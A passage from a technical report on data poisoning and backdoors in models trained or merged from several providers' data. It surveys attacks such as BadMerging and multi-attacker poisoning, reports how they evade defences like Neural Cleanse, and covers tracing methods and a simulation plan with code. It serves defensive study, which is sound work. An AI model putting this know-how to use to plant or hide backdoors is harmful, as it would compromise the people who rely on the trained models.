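The attackers in those experiments didn't know that anyone would merge their models. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who knows this. They found that the ASR of existing attacks on image models fell below 20% after merging, but that of their own attack exceeded 90% with a single malicious contributor. The attacker trains the backdoor to work whether the merge gives the malicious model a large or small share.

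In one of their scenarios, several companies merge models trained on private data, which is close to the arrangement in this report. The attacker can target a class that only another company's model was trained to recognise. According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), researchers have also built attacks of this kind for language models.

How well BadMerging works depends on which tasks the other models were trained for. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored image model with five clean ones. When the clean models were trained for different tasks, BadMerging had an ASR of 99.9%. When all six were trained for the same task, its ASR was 97.0% on a 100-class selection from ImageNet but only 34.9% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Ordinary patch attacks on a single task had an ASR below 1%. A client whose providers all train models for the same task is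 therefore somewhat better protected. However, when Pawlak and colleagues strengthened both attacks, each had an ASR of 100% on both datasets.

As a defence, they propose training a backdoor with a known trigger, such as a white square, and subtracting its direction from the merged model. In a merge of ten models on the ImageNet selection, this cut BadMerging's ASR from 84.0% to 66.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. It had almost no effect on the strengthened attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest merging in an extra model that the client has trained to resist artificial triggers, but the client needs clean data and the means to train it.

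### Shared triggers and similar triggers

Li and colleagues tested what happens when several providers have the same backdoor. They averaged versions of RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, trained on SST-2:

| Models averaged | ASR, BadNet | ASR, InsertSent |
|---|---|---|
| One BadNet, one InsertSent | 56.3% | 7.4% |
| Two BadNet, two InsertSent | 56.3% | 7.4% |
| One BadNet, one InsertSent, one LWS | 9.5% | 3.4% |

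Doubling the number of models had no effect, but adding one with a third backdoor helped a lot. The first two rows match to the decimal, as do the corresponding results for two other pairs of attacks. This would happen if the two BadNet models were copies of each other and the two InsertSent models were too. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but it probably doesn't show what happens when two providers train separately on the same poison.

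Another of their experiments may come closer. On CIFAR-10, they averaged a model with a patch backdoor and one with a "physical" backdoor, meant to work on real objects. Both attacks had an ASR of 39.5% afterwards, and two other merging methods also gave the two attacks equal rates. This suggests that both models were reacting to nearly the same trigger. When the partner was clean, the patch attack's ASR was 19.4% and the physical attack's was 10.1%, about the rate for a clean model. If this reading is right, a shared trigger survived much better than a private one but not in full. (On TinyImageNet the two rates differed, so the triggers may not have been identical.)

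Merging two SST-2 models that linked the same rare-word trigger to opposite classes didn't make the backdoors cancel out. One kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 78.0%, while the other fell to 2.4%.

Among the directions that Pawlak and colleagues calculated for separate backdoors, the average cosine similarity was 0.39 to 0.47 for simple patch attacks and 0.60 to 0.72 for BadMerging, whose triggers exploit weaknesses in the common starting model. If five providers' models all learned the same patch backdoor, a similarity of 0.39 to 0.47 would mean that the merged model keeps 51% to 57% of each change, compared with 20% for a backdoor that only one model learned. These similarities may partly result from how the directions were calculated. In their method for strengthening attacks, Pawlak and colleagues subtract several clean models from the same backdoored one, and the resulting differences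 can have a similarity of about 0.5 purely because they share a model.

Triggers that look different can also reinforce each other. Adding one backdoor's direction to a model raised another's attack success rate, strongly when only the random seed or patch position differed and less when the target class or task differed. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that new and existing backdoors cluster together inside language models, and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes removing a "backdoor direction" from a language model with a small change to its parameters. The faults of two providers with different triggers may therefore be less independent than the client hopes.

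### Language models and the alternative of requiring agreement

Merging has also worked on language models, at least against attackers who didn't plan for it. Arora and colleagues took a model trained to classify text as positive whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and averaged it with one clean model. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model alone. For a backdoor that made a model produce a harmful piece of text, the rate fell from 98.5% to 2.0%.

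In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) compare averaging with a stricter rule. They fine-tune one model for each data source and let the models write new training answers together, one token at a time. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it:

$$s(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v)$$

The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1, and a new model learns from the answers. Suppose two honest models give a harmful token a probability of 1% and a safe one 99%, while a poisoned model gives them 90% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives the harmful token 31%. Taking the minimum for each token gives the harmful one 1% and the safe one 10%, or 9% and 91% after rescaling.

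In one experiment, four models all learned to recognise what a user was asking for, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. Averaging their changes kept the useful skill, but the merged model gave more bad advice when more of the four had learned it. A related rule keeps a change only if all the models moved in the same direction from the starting model. Under this rule, the merged model gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of answers, even when three of the four models had learned to give it. It recognised 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, up from 65.8% before fine-tuning.

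Requiring unanimity is a problem when providers have private records, because it also discards anything useful that only some of them taught. When three of four sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke, none of the 128 answers contained a joke under the unanimous rule, while 104 did when only three models had to agree. But in the medical experiment, requiring only three to agree allowed 36 bad answers out of 80 when three models were bad, compared with 1 when only one was.

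Narang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is a measure of support, not correctness, and that their experiments don't show whether independently collected datasets differ enough in practice.

### What overlap does to the average

For the five providers with 18,000 records each, the formula gives these shares of the backdoor's change, assuming every provider with the poison learns the backdoor equally well. Pawlak and colleagues found a similarity of roughly 0.45 for simple patches.

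| Where the poison is | Providers that learn it | Share kept if $\rho = 1$ | Share kept if $\rho = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's private records | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Shared records, altered by one provider and passed to two others | 3 | 60% | 38% |
| Shared records, at the source | 5 | 100% | 56% |

These figures are shares of a change in parameters, and the attack success rate could be much higher or lower. But they show that merging, like majority voting, relies on the providers having different faults. An honest provider that trained on the shared poisoned data contributes as much of the backdoor as a dishonest one.

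Overlap in clean records may help, because it probably keeps the models closer together. Arora and colleagues' tests gave mixed evidence. Averaging the poisoned model with a single clean model weakened the BadNet, Syntactic and LWS attacks most when the clean model was trained on SST-2 rather than on other reviews, but a clean model trained on Amazon reviews did better against InsertSent and BITE. If overlap does help, the client wants providers with the same clean records but different poison, which it can't arrange without knowing which records are poisoned.

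Assigning each shared record to only one provider may not solve this. If each provider's 36 or so poisoned records are enough to plant the backdoor, all five models will still learn it. The client would need models trained on records from other sources. If the five models learned the backdoor identically, adding five without it would only halve its share of the average.

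## Several attackers at once, and tracing the responsible provider

If the client pools its providers' data and trains a single model, it has no other models to outvote or dilute a backdoor. Several providers may have poisoned the same pool, each with its own trigger. Their backdoors might interfere with each other, or the model might learn them all. The two main studies of this question seem to have opposite results.

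### When backdoors interfere

*Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) treats poisoning by several attackers as a game. Each of $N$ attackers contributes a dataset, and one defender trains a model on all the data. Without knowing anything about the other attackers' data, each attacker chooses its target class, how many of its own records to poison, and how much of each image its trigger covers. Each trigger is a different random pattern of coloured pixels. An attacker's payoff is its attack success rate (ASR).

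| Dataset | ASR, 1 attacker | Average ASR, 100 attackers | Triggered images classified correctly, 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.1% | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 12.1% | 15.5% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 100.0% | 12.6% | 10.0% |

All four datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. Datta and Shadbolt call this drop the "backfiring effect" and describe it as a natural defence. The defence is only partial, because the model hardly ever classifies the triggered images correctly either. For example, it would no longer reliably mistake a stop sign with a trigger for a speed-limit sign, but it wouldn't reliably recognise it as a stop sign.

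The average attack success rate (ASR) falls less when there are fewer attackers. A follow-up on CIFAR-10, *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022), reports an average ASR of 39.0% with two attackers, 28.5% with five and 21.0% with ten.

Part of the decline is built into the experiments. Each attacker's share of poisoned records in the pool is

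$$\rho = \frac{(1 - V_d)\,p}{N}$$

where $V_d$ is the defender's own share of the data and $p$ is the share of its records that each attacker poisons. With $V_d = 0.1$ and $p = 0.55$, a single attacker poisons 49.5% of the pool, but each of 100 attackers poisons only 0.5%. Adding attackers therefore makes each one weaker.

That can't be the whole explanation, though, because 100 attackers with these small shares succeed almost every time if they agree on a target class:

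| Target classes of the 100 attackers | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| 20 attackers on each of five classes | 20.4% |
| 40 on one class, 20 on each of three others | 30.8% |
| All 100 on one class | 99.8% |

A simple explanation fits these figures, but not those from a test with only five attackers. The random triggers resemble each other, so the model may learn that an image has a trigger without learning whose it is. If it then picks each target class in proportion to how many attackers chose it, the average ASR is the sum of the squares of those proportions. That gives $5 \times 0.2^2 = 20\%$ in the first row, $0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 28\%$ in the second and 100% in the third. In the five-attacker test, the average ASR was 6.6% with separate target classes, where the same calculation gives 20%, and 93.7% with a common target class.

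Datta and Shadbolt's explanation is that a network can hold only a few subnetworks that respond to triggers, and training adds one only if doing so lowers the total error. However, attacks were no more successful on larger networks. With five attackers, the average attack success rate was below 40% on every network they tried, from about 16,000 parameters to 129 million.

Attacks did worse in these experiments when the triggers were as different as possible, which attackers might try in order to avoid interference. With 100 such triggers and a common target class, the ASR was 23.8%, and the model classified 59.2% of the triggered images correctly, so the triggers seem to have had little effect. It's hard to see why, since the labels don't conflict when all the attackers share a target class.

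### When backdoors coexist

In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 with seven kinds of attack at once. Each attack had its own target class, and no image carried two triggers. The last column of the table gives the results with the researchers' own defence, BaDLoss.

| Attack | ASR alone | ASR with the other six | ASR with the other six, after BaDLoss |
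|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 92.9% | 91.6% | 1.7% |
| Single pixel | 67.1% | 35.0% | 0.9% |
| Faint random noise | 100.0% | 99.3% | 6.2% |
| Faint dimple pattern | 99.9% | 96.7% | 4.3% |
| Faint stripes, labels left correct | 18.9% | 45.4% | 33.5% |
| Narcissus (an optimised trigger) | 75.6% | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Change to the image's frequencies | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Average | 79.2% | 81.1% | 8.0% |

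The model learned nearly all of the attacks, and its clean accuracy was 91.8%, about the same as with one attack at a time. The Narcissus attack used just 25 images. On German traffic signs, the single-pixel attack had an ASR of 1.0% alone and 93.1% alongside five other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch attack, which uses the same corner of the image, made the network more sensitive to that corner. If so, one attacker can unintentionally help another, even when they target different classes.

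The two studies mostly measure different things. Datta and Shadbolt's attackers all used the same kind of trigger, together poisoned about half of the pool in the cooperation tests, and each got a smaller share as their number grew. Alex and colleagues' attacks were very different from each other, kept their full poisoning rates, and made up about 8% of the data. Similar triggers with conflicting labels can plausibly interfere while dissimilar ones coexist. However, Datta and Shadbolt's result for very different triggers conflicts with the later study, and neither paper resolves the conflict. A client can't count on interference because it doesn't choose the attackers' triggers.

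Interference also does not protect against poison in shared records. Every copy has the same trigger and target class, so the pool looks the same as it would with a single attacker.

### Defences built for one attacker

Several attacks at once can defeat a defence that works against each of them separately. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that needs a much smaller trigger than the others. If most classes are under attack, small triggers are normal and none stands out. With Neural Cleanse, the average attack success rate on the traffic signs was 9.7% for single attacks and 89.2% for six at once, the same as with no defence.

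Spectral Signatures removes the 15% of records with the most unusual internal features. On CIFAR-10, it cut the dimple attack's ASR to 1.9% when that was the only attack, but left it at 99.8% when all seven were present. A method based on image frequencies gave a lower average ASR, but it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell to 9.8%.

BaDLoss starts from the observation that a model may learn poisoned images unusually fast or unusually slowly. The client:

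1. trains a model for 30 passes through the data, including 250 images it knows to be clean, and records the loss (the size of the model's error) on every image after each pass;
2. compares each image's sequence of losses with the 50 most similar sequences from the clean images;
3. discards the 40% of images that are furthest from the clean ones, then trains a new model on the rest.

With all the attacks present, the average ASR with BaDLoss was 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by 3.3 and 2.3 percentage points. In their abstract, Alex and colleagues compare these results with averages of 64.5% and 84.3% for "other defenses", but those averages include the model with no defence. Without it, the averages are 61.7% and 83.5%, still far above those with BaDLoss.

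A fairer test would let the other methods discard as much data as BaDLoss, which removed 40% of the images when only 8% to 10% were poisoned. At least three quarters of the images it removed were therefore clean. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may remove too many records from rare classes. A client with several providers could then lose most of what one specialised provider contributed.

Researchers still usually assume a single attacker. For example, *SCR* (November 2026), a method for detecting poisoned images, considers one malicious contributor with one target class.

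### Keeping track of contributors

A client that pools its data often discards useful information about who supplied each record. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) proposes keeping this information and training one model for each contributor. Each model learns from its contributor's labelled images and from the other contributors' images without labels. The defense then combines the models' predictions by vote. A malicious contributor's wrong labels reach only its own model, while its images can still be of some use to the others.

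The experiments in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* used five contributors with no records in common. Up to three were malicious, and each of these supplied 10% of the data and poisoned all of it. With one attacker, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave a model that classified 12.3% of triggered images correctly. The vote got 93.4% right, the same as on clean images. (Clean accuracy was also higher than the ordinary model's 87.3%, but the two methods used different networks.)

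The defence held even with three attackers, when most of the five models had a backdoor, because each attacker had its own target class and trigger, so no trigger worked on more than one model. Poisoned records held by three contributors would probably defeat the defence, unless the client treated those records as coming from a sixth contributor and trained the other five models without their labels.

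Datta and Shadbolt's follow-up tests a related defence, agent indexing. For each contributor, the client trains a model on everyone else's data and uses it whenever that contributor submits an input. With ten attackers, agent indexing lowered the average ASR from 21.0% to 10.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 11.5% to 55.8%. The defence works only if the attacker submits the input under its own name, which a real attacker would avoid. Overlap would also undermine it, because leaving out one provider's dataset doesn't remove the copies that other providers hold.

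### How UTrace scores each data owner

These defences try to stop a backdoor from working without identifying who planted it. Tracing starts after somebody notices a bad prediction and the client wants to know whose data caused it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) does this for data owners who train a model together through secure multiparty computation, which SafeNet also uses.

The method relies on gradients. A record's gradient shows how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce the error on that record. If training on a record pushes the model towards the bad prediction, the record's gradient and the prediction's gradient should point in similar directions. UTrace saves copies of the model during training and adds up the similarity over all of them:

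$$I(z, \hat{z}) = \sum_t \eta_t \cos\big(g_t(z),\, g_t(\hat{z})\big)$$

Here $z$ is a training record, $\hat{z}$ is the input paired with the model's wrong answer, $g_t$ is the gradient at saved copy $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that point. An owner's responsibility score is the average of its $k$ highest values, with $k = 32$ for images.

Averaging only the $k$ highest scores keeps an owner's clean records from diluting the scores of the poisoned ones. Suppose an owner has 5,000 records, of which 32 are poisoned and score 0.9 while the rest score 0. The average over all records is 0.006, but the average of the top 32 is 0.9. The choice of $k$ matters a lot, and a client wouldn't know the best value in advance. With four poisoned owners and a patch attack, raising $k$ from 32 to 64 cut the share of poisoned owners that UTrace caught from nearly 100% to under 40%.

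Rose and colleagues mostly used ten owners with almost the same mix of classes, one to four of whom had poisoned data. They set the cut-off so that ordinary mistakes by clean models would cause a false accusation about 0.1% of the time. The table compares UTrace with "unlearning", an older approach that makes the model approximately forget each owner's data in turn and checks whether the bad prediction goes away.

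| Attack on CIFAR-10 | UTrace, 1 poisoned owner | UTrace, 4 | Unlearning, 1 | Unlearning, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a wrong label (BadNets) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels on a group of similar images (Subpopulation) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Slightly altered images, one target image (Witches' Brew) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Slightly altered images, backdoor (Sleeper Agent) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

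UTrace is therefore reliable against crude patches but unreliable against subtler attacks, particularly when several owners are involved. Unlearning scored perfectly on patches but falsely accused up to 2.5% of clean owners, compared with at most 0.02% for UTrace. When the attacker added random wrong labels to a single owner's patched images, unlearning caught that owner only 22.1% of the time, compared with 99.5% for UTrace.

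UTrace ranked owners more reliably than it flagged them. In the Witches' Brew tests with four poisoned owners, it flagged nobody, but it always ranked a poisoned owner first. One likely reason is that UTrace applies its cut-off to standardised scores. If one owner in ten has a high score and the rest are equal, that owner lies three standard deviations above the average, but four owners with equally high scores would lie only 1.2 above it. A client may therefore learn more by investigating the top-ranked owner than by waiting for UTrace to flag someone.

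With 20 owners, eight of them poisoned, UTrace identified 43.2% of the poisoned owners in the patch attack and 60.2% in the Subpopulation attack. Rose and colleagues didn't test owners with very different mixes of classes in these experiments, so it's unclear how UTrace would score a specialised hospital.

UTrace also needs an accurate record of the training. In Rose and colleagues' system, the servers produce this record jointly. A provider that trains alone could falsify it. The provider could also plant the backdoor by changing the parameters directly, in which case the backdoor would not come from any of the training data.

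### Other ways to trace poison

Some researchers trace the participants in federated learning instead. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) looks for sudden changes in a participant's updates from one round to the next. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified input, as UTrace does. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that such methods typically need gradients stored during training, which developers of code-completion models don't keep.

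Gradients may also be less informative for language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces individual records rather than their owners, fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Gradient methods did badly at finding the poisoned examples because they looked so much like the clean ones. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, found nearly all of them. UTrace did better than those gradient methods on film reviews, but with a rare-character trigger it still caught only 82.8% of the poisoned owners when there was one and 33.6% when there were four.

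*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) study tracing in systems that look up texts before they answer. This is a different problem because the poisoned text is still in a database, where the client can search for it.

### When three providers supplied the same poisoned record

In the five-provider example, suppose that provider A altered 180 shared records and passed them to B and C, while D and E kept the clean originals. The client pools everything, trains one model and later finds the backdoor. It could retrain the model without each provider's data in turn, or calculate scores as UTrace does. The scores here are invented:

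| Provider left out or scored | Backdoor after retraining without its data | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| A | still there | 0.90 |
| B | still there | 0.90 |
| C | still there | 0.90 |
| D | still there | 0.15 |
| E | still there | 0.12 |

Retraining clears everybody, because two other providers' copies of the poison always remain. Rose and colleagues prove an idealised version of this. Let $L_c$ and $L_p$ be a model's average error on the clean and the poisoned data, and let $\alpha$ be the clean share of the pool. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

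$$\alpha L_c(\theta) + (1 - \alpha) L_p(\theta)$$

If some model does as well as possible on both kinds of data, then every model that minimises the sum does too, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Removing one provider's copies changes $\alpha$ but not the set of best models. Real training doesn't find a perfect minimum, so removing copies might weaken the backdoor a little.

The responsibility scores have the opposite problem. A record's similarity to the bad prediction doesn't depend on how many copies exist, so all three holders get the same high score. Rose and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one if A, B and C colluded. If B and C are honest, UTrace wrongly implicates them. Removing duplicates could make this worse, because if the client keeps one copy and records only one provider's name, the blame may fall entirely on B.

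This is an inference from how the scores work. Rose and colleagues gave each owner separate records in their experiments, and nobody seems to have tested tracing with partly overlapping datasets. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for people trying to prove that a model was trained on their images, because real training data contains duplicates and mixes many sources.

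To separate the possibilities, the client needs a history of each record as well as a list of its holders. Every time a record changes hands, the sender and the recipient could both sign an entry with its hash, the date and their names. The entry for a record's first appearance should also say where it came from. If the client finds poisoned records, it can then look for the point at which the hash changed:

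| What the log shows | Where the change happened |
|---|---|
| The client sent out the poisoned version itself | At the source, before any provider had the data |
| A received the clean version, and B and C received the poisoned one from A | At A |
| A, B and C each received the clean version and each submitted the same poisoned one | At all three, through collusion or something they share, such as a labelling tool |
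| A, B and C each downloaded the poisoned version from the same website | At the website or earlier |

When the client removes duplicates, it should keep every holder's name and history with the remaining copy. It also needs evidence of which version the provider trained on, for example from an AFTUNE-style audit.

Two signatures are better than one because A might otherwise deny having sent anything. Even a complete log only shows where a record changed, and an intruder in A's storage would leave the same entries as a dishonest employee. If A collected the records itself, there may be no clean version to compare them with, so the log would show that the poison entered through A but not whether A knew.

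## Simulating providers with overlapping data on a benchmark

Hardly anyone has tested these defences on providers whose datasets only partly overlap, though the experiments aren't hard to set up. One person can simulate every provider with a public dataset such as CIFAR-10 and, unlike a real client, knows which records are poisoned and which providers hold them.

1. Pick a dataset and set aside clean images that no provider will train on. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images will do, half for the detector to use and half for measuring the results.
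2. Choose the number of providers, how many records each one holds, how many of those it shares, and how evenly to spread the classes.
3. Choose which providers are malicious, if any, and whether the poison goes into shared or private records.
4. Train one model per provider. Each provider needs its own random seed for the starting parameters, the order of the batches, and the flips and crops.
5. Measure each model's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), then run the detector, the vote or the merge.
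6. Repeat everything with new seeds, including the split, and do some runs with no poison at all.

### Fixing the overlap

The simplest method for step 2 comes from *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether models trained on overlapping data end up alike. It sets the overlap separately within each class. If each dataset has $s$ images of a class and the overlap fraction is $o$, the two datasets share $os$ of those images, and each has $(1-o)s$ images that the other lacks. Both datasets keep the same size and class mix at every overlap level, so neither size nor class mix can explain a difference in results between levels.

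Together the two datasets need $(2-o)s$ different images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, so an experiment that includes $o = 0$ can give each provider at most 2,500 images per class, or 25,000 in total. The two providers then hold 50,000 different images with no overlap, 37,500 with 50% overlap and 25,000 with full overlap. This drop doesn't matter much when comparing two models, but a vote or a merge could do worse at high overlap simply because the models were trained on fewer different images in total.

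Drawing each provider's records independently does not prevent overlap. Two providers that each draw 25,000 of the 50,000 images at random will share about 12,500, or 50% of each provider's dataset.

With more than two providers, the overlap fraction doesn't fully describe how the datasets overlap. Suppose five providers each have 1,000 images per class, and any two of them share 250. All five could hold the same 250, or each pair could share a different 250. The overlap fraction is 25% either way, but a poisoned shared record reaches five providers in the first case and only two in the second, and two poisoned models can't win a majority vote of five. It therefore helps to also report how many providers hold each record.

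### Making the labels uneven

Real providers rarely have the same mix of classes. Researchers in federated learning usually imitate this with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. For each class, the experimenter draws one share per provider and divides the images accordingly. The probability density of the shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,\beta - 1}$$

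The parameter $\beta$ controls how uneven the shares are. When $\beta$ is large, every provider gets close to $1/n$ of the class. When $\beta = 1$, all possible divisions are equally likely. When $\beta$ is well below 1, one or two providers get most of the class and the others get almost nothing. (Many papers call this parameter $\alpha$, which is also Li and colleagues' symbol for the overlap fraction.) The standard deviation of one provider's share is

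$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n^2(n\beta+1)}}$$

For five providers dividing 4,000 images of a class, the average is 800 images each, and the spread around it is:

| $\beta$ | Standard deviation of one provider's share | In images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 percentage points | 71 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 224 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 653 |
| 0.1 | 32.7 | 1,306 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a single provider gets more than 90% of a class roughly four times in ten. This is a harsh test, though not unreasonable if one of the providers is a specialist.

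To combine uneven labels with a controlled overlap, the experimenter can keep the shared records balanced and apply the Dirichlet draw only to the private ones:

```
def split(labels, n, shared, private, beta, rng):
    parts = [[] for _ in range(n)]
    for c in np.unique(labels):
        idx = rng.permutation(np.flatnonzero(labels == c))
        core = idx[:shared]                       # every provider gets these
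        rest = idx[shared : shared + n * private] # one provider gets each of these
        p = np.full(n, 1/n) if beta is None else rng.dirichlet([beta] * n)
        cuts = np.rint(np.cumsum(p)[:-1] * len(rest)).astype(int)
        for i, own in enumerate(np.split(rest, cuts)):
            parts[i].extend([*core, *own])
    return parts

for run in range(20):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(run)
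    parts = split(labels, n=5, shared=1000, private=800, beta=None, rng=rng)
    poison = choose_poison(parts, place="shared", number=180, rng=rng)
    models = [train(parts[i], poison[i], seed=1000*run + i) for i in range(5)]
    save(parts, poison, clean_accuracy(models), asr(models), detector(models))
```

The function `choose_poison` lists the records that each provider receives in poisoned form. With these settings, the code reproduces the 50,000-record example, in which each of five providers holds 18,000 records. Setting `beta=1` keeps the 10,000 shared records but lets the number of private records vary, so a typical provider holds 16,000 to 20,000 records and has an overlap fraction of 50% to 63% with the others. Because of this variation, the code saves the actual split from every run.

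### FoolsGold's grid

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) describes an older experiment that resembles an overlap experiment but isn't quite one. It introduces FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning against an attacker who joins under several false identities, known as sybils. Sybils all push the model towards the same goal, so FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar. The defence would fail if honest participants' updates were just as similar, so the researchers checked for this with a grid of 25 combinations.

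Each simulation had ten honest participants and five sybils. The honest participants drew 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images evenly from all classes, and the rest from a single class. The sybils' evenly drawn share varied independently over the same five levels, with class 0 as their single class, and they relabelled every 0 as a 1. On both MNIST and a collection of faces, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of the targeted images in every combination of the two shares.

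Fung and colleagues call the evenly drawn part "shared" data, but participants share the same mix of classes, not the same records. Two participants with 100% shared data might have no images in common. The grid therefore tests label balance, but doesn't show whether FoolsGold would penalize honest providers that hold many of the same records. Varying the honest and malicious data separately is still a good idea and easy to copy.

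Another of their experiments shows why label balance matters. Ten honest participants each held MNIST images of a different digit, and the attackers labelled 1s as 7s. With one attacker, the finished model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96.2%. This happened even though honest participants outnumbered attackers five to one, because only one of the honest participants had correctly labelled 1s. A simulation with uneven labels should record how many honest providers hold the class under attack, as well as the total number of honest providers.

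### Where to put the poison

For a first experiment, two providers with 25,000 images each are enough. Poisoning 250 images gives each affected provider a rate of 1%:

| Condition | Provider A | Provider B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | Clean | Clean | False alarms |
| Private, one provider | 250 private images poisoned | Clean | The case that suits a comparison of models best |
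| Private, both providers | 250 private images poisoned | 250 other private images poisoned, same trigger | Collusion without common poison |
| Shared, at the source | 250 shared images poisoned | The same 250, also poisoned | Two honest providers with the same poison |
| Shared, one provider's copies | 250 shared images poisoned | Clean originals of the same 250 | Whether the clean originals make a difference |

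The number of poisoned images and the poisoning rate are the same for every affected provider, so any difference between the conditions comes from where the poison is. Comparing the third and fourth rows is particularly useful because both models learn the same trigger in each row, but only in the fourth do they learn it from the same images. If a detector does equally badly on both rows, the shared trigger is causing the failure, and overlap is dangerous only because it spreads the trigger.

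For each split, the experimenter trains a clean model, a model with private poison and a model with shared poison for each provider. These six models are enough for all five conditions because they can be paired in different ways. With no overlap there are no shared records to poison, and with full overlap there are no private ones, so those two cases need only four models each. Twenty runs at overlaps of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% take 520 models, and a smaller version with only 0%, 50% and 100% takes 280.

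In these conditions the attacker only changes data. Testing an attacker who also controls training requires separate runs, in which provider A can also change the learning rate, train for longer or try to imitate a clean model. Overlap may help this attacker, because the more records the two providers share, the more closely provider A can approximate the other provider's model by training its own copy.

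### How overlap changes clean models

For their image models, Li and colleagues mostly trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. They also trained small language models on Shakespeare and on simple stories, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images. For each overlap level, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models.

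CKA rose steadily as the overlap increased, both on test data from the same source as the training data and on data from unrelated sources, such as images of house numbers for a model trained on CIFAR-10. A straight line generally fitted the results well. The few exceptions were among the autoencoders, which Li and colleagues suspect were too small to learn rich features.

Uneven labels had a less predictable effect. In another experiment, the researchers varied how many classes the two models shared, and models with more shared classes also shared more images. CKA usually rose with this overlap too. But for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, models that shared more classes had lower CKA on images from the training distribution. The researchers attribute this to features spreading more widely when a model handles a greater variety of classes. A client therefore can't assume that a specialised provider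 will always look less similar to the rest.

All of these models were clean, so a low CKA score has at least two possible causes: one of the models has a backdoor, or the two providers had few records in common. In an invented example, clean pairs score between 0.85 and 0.89 when the providers have identical data, and between 0.78 and 0.82 when they have no records in common. A cut-off of 0.84 would work well for identical data but would wrongly flag every clean pair with no shared records. A cut-off of 0.77 would suit providers with no shared records, but with identical data it would miss a backdoor that lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.80.

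So the client has to set a detector's threshold on clean pairs with the same overlap as the pair it wants to judge. The pairs should also match in dataset size, class mix and training recipe. The same probably applies to RTTD's distances.

If the cut-off is the lowest score among $k$ clean pairs, the chance that a new clean pair scores even lower is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With 20 pairs this is 4.8%, and reducing it to 1% takes 99 pairs. The formula works for any distribution of scores, but the pairs must be independent. Twenty models can form 190 pairs, but at most ten of them can be chosen so that no two share a model, so 20 independent pairs require 40 models.

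Calibrating the threshold this way is easy in a simulation but awkward in practice, because a client that outsources its training can't easily train 40 clean models. It could calibrate on a small public dataset with the same overlap, but nobody knows how well that threshold would carry over to the real task. The client also needs to know the overlap, which it can work out from hashes of the providers' records.

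### Measuring the results

An experimenter should exclude images of the target class when computing the ASR, and report a clean model's ASR alongside it. Some poisoned models won't have learned the backdoor, so their ASR will be hardly above a clean model's. Counting these models as misses unfairly lowers a detector's detection rate, but dropping them without saying so makes the attack look more reliable than it is. Reporting the detection rate both with and without them avoids both problems.

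Experiments should also report results for each condition separately. A detector that catches every backdoor in private records and none in shared records has an average detection rate of 50%, which wrongly suggests that it is mediocre on both.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector's true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean models is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

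$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For the perfect scores that Wang and colleagues reported on 20 clean models per attack, this gives the limit of about 14% already mentioned. The table gives the upper limit for other sample sizes, and for a detector that raised one false alarm:

| Clean models tested | Limit after no false alarms | Limit after one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
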